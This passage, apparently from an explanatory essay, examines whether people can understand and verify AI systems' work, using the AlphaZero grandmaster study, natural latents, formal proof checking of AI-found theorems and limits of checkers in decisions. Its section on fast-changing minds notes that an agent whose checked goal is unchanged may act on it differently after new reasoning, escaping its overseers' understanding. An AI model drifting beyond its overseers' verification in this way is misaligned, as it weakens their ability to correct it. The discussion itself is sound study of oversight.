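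The grandmasters didn't grasp some of AlphaZero's other ideas. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a concept that involves gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. The grandmaster who had studied this concept considered AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle but rejected it because the reply seemed to let Black keep the extra material. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

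Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study is a proof of concept. It had only four players, the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the first round may simply have taught the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out. The conditions were also unusually good for learning. The players were among the best in the world, and although their time was limited, they could analyse each position in depth and test ideas by working through the moves.

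### Concepts that can be translated

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero partly because they already had much in common with it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that different AI models are also coming to represent things more alike. They found that better language models group things more as image models do. However, the similarity reached only 0.16 on their scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

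Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such agreement is guaranteed. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables, which statisticians call latents. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
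- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can work it out from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

If Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, Alice can be sure that hers is a function of his if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent must capture everything the two observations have in common, because otherwise they would still be connected once we knew it. Redundancy makes Alice's latent part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of his only if it can be worked out from either one. For the gas, Bob might track the temperature plus the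 position of every molecule in the left half. His concept is far more complicated than Alice's, but he can still tell her the temperature.

Many situations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two sensors each report "hot" half the time and agree 90 per cent of the time. Alice uses the first sensor's reading to explain the pattern, and Bob uses the second's. Both explanations satisfy mediation, but neither determines the other. If Alice tells Bob her reading before he sees his own, his uncertainty about his own falls from one bit to 0.47 bits, not to zero. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem also holds approximately, so a latent that nearly meets the conditions is nearly translatable, but these sensors are too unreliable for that to help much.

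The theorem helps explain why people and machines can often agree about temperatures and colours, which show up in many places at once. But it assumes that both parties make the same predictions, and their predictions often differ where a new concept matters most. AlphaZero and a grandmaster expect different results from the same queen sacrifice. The official thought a letter about passwords would help the claimant, but the caseworker would have known it wouldn't. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and finding it might take an enormous calculation.

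### Proofs that people accept without understanding

In mathematics, people can sometimes do without a translation. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language, such as Lean. The checker can then test the steps without an explanation of why they are there, and people who trust the checker can accept the proof without one too.

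In 2026 this became a way of accepting major results. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), a Lean version was ready the day after the models found the proof. Specialists could know the theorem was true long before they had worked through the proof.

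They still had to understand the theorem. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. The proof also has a computer-checkable version. Someone who remembers only that "the equations blow up" could easily confuse this result with the September one. A checker will confirm either theorem, but that doesn't show which one a reader has in mind. Definitions can also mislead people. In Lean's main mathematical library, 1 divided by 0 equals 0, because that convention makes many formulas easier to handle. A person who didn't know this could read a correct theorem and draw a false conclusion.

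With that proviso, proof checking is a practical example of Juba and Sudan's result that a stranger can reliably help with problems whose answers we can verify. The 10,000 agents may have used ideas that no person has ever had, but that doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

Many mathematicians want more than a checked proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they objected that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Better proof checkers would not answer this objection, because it concerns what a proof is for. A mathematician who understands why a proof works can use its idea on another problem, or notice that the theorem holds more widely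 than anyone has stated.

People can also come to understand an AI system's work after it is done, however. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. They could hardly have done so without understanding much of it. But AI can produce proofs faster than experts can study them.

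### Which decisions have a checker

A checker works if people can state exactly what they want and if everything that matters is in the formal description. Some parts of ordinary decisions meet these conditions:

| Decision | What a program could check | What it couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital rota | No nurse works two shifts in a row | Whether the rota is fair |
| Stopping a benefit | No payment stops until the claimant has confirmed the extra income | Whether she understood the question |
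| Drone attack | The drone never fires outside a set area, if its position is accurate | Whether a soldier in the area is trying to surrender |

The checks are worth having. The benefits office could accept payment software rewritten by an AI agent without understanding the new code, as long as a checker had proved that the code could never stop a payment before the claimant confirmed the income. But the proof would cover only the software. If a claimant's partner controls her post and confirms the income in her name, the software will stop her payment, as the proof allows.

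Other decisions can be checked only when it is too late, or not at all. A doctor may learn from a patient's recovery that an AI diagnosis was right, but only after choosing the treatment. If a parole board keeps a prisoner in custody because of a high risk score, nobody will find out what the prisoner would have done outside. In such cases people have to judge the machine's reasons or evidence themselves, which reviewers find difficult, and how much understanding they share with the machine matters again.

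### Can people keep up with a mind that keeps changing?

People and AI systems may share less understanding in future. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment as tsvibt (2023), argues that a mind becomes alien to people as it gains structure that they lack. For example, an outsider listening to set theorists discuss "HOD mice" can tell that they are reasoning but can't follow the argument or judge whether it is valid. An alien mind would also keep changing, because the sources of its new ideas would themselves be new to people.

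An agent's new ideas can even undermine an observer's existing understanding of it. If a programmer rewrites one function, other code that calls it may behave differently, although nobody has changed that code. Similarly, an agent may keep a goal that people fully understand but act on it differently after learning a new way to reason about consequences. A person who had already checked the goal would have no reason to check it again.

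Benson-Tilsen grants that people could still benefit from such a mind. It could help them gain its understanding themselves, or use that understanding on their behalf, as a plumber does for someone who knows nothing about pipes. He also makes an exception for a search with a unique answer that people can verify, since they can then ignore how the machine found it. Proof checking comes close to this. His argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how quickly people would fall behind.

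The chess study supports the more hopeful possibility that people can learn from AI. AlphaZero used concepts that even world champions found unnatural, and the champions seem to have learned some of them from a handful of examples. But they learned from a fixed version of AlphaZero, and each studied only three or four concepts. If software acquires new concepts faster than anyone can study them, its users may understand the current version badly even if they understood last year's well.

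People also need a way to tell whether the teaching has worked, especially when neither side has a word for the new idea. Cardier (2024), in *Communicating Unnamable Risks*, imagines a rescue robot that finds an unconscious man lying in water from a broken pipe. The robot has words for floods, tides and puddles but not for this situation. It explains that the water is rising like a flood but over too small an area, and spreading like a tide but with no connection to the sea. From this, the human controller works out that the man may drown, names the situation "pipe water", and tests whether the robot can use the new term.

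This is a proposal, not an experiment, and a current language model would simply report a burst pipe. Testing a new term is still useful for concepts that neither side can yet name. Cardier wants the controller to keep asking questions until they reach a case where the term doesn't apply, but the sample conversation never reaches one. The robot answers every question by saying it will follow its procedure for any water, so it may have learned only that "pipe water" is wet. The controller could have checked by asking whether a puddle of rain was also pipe water.
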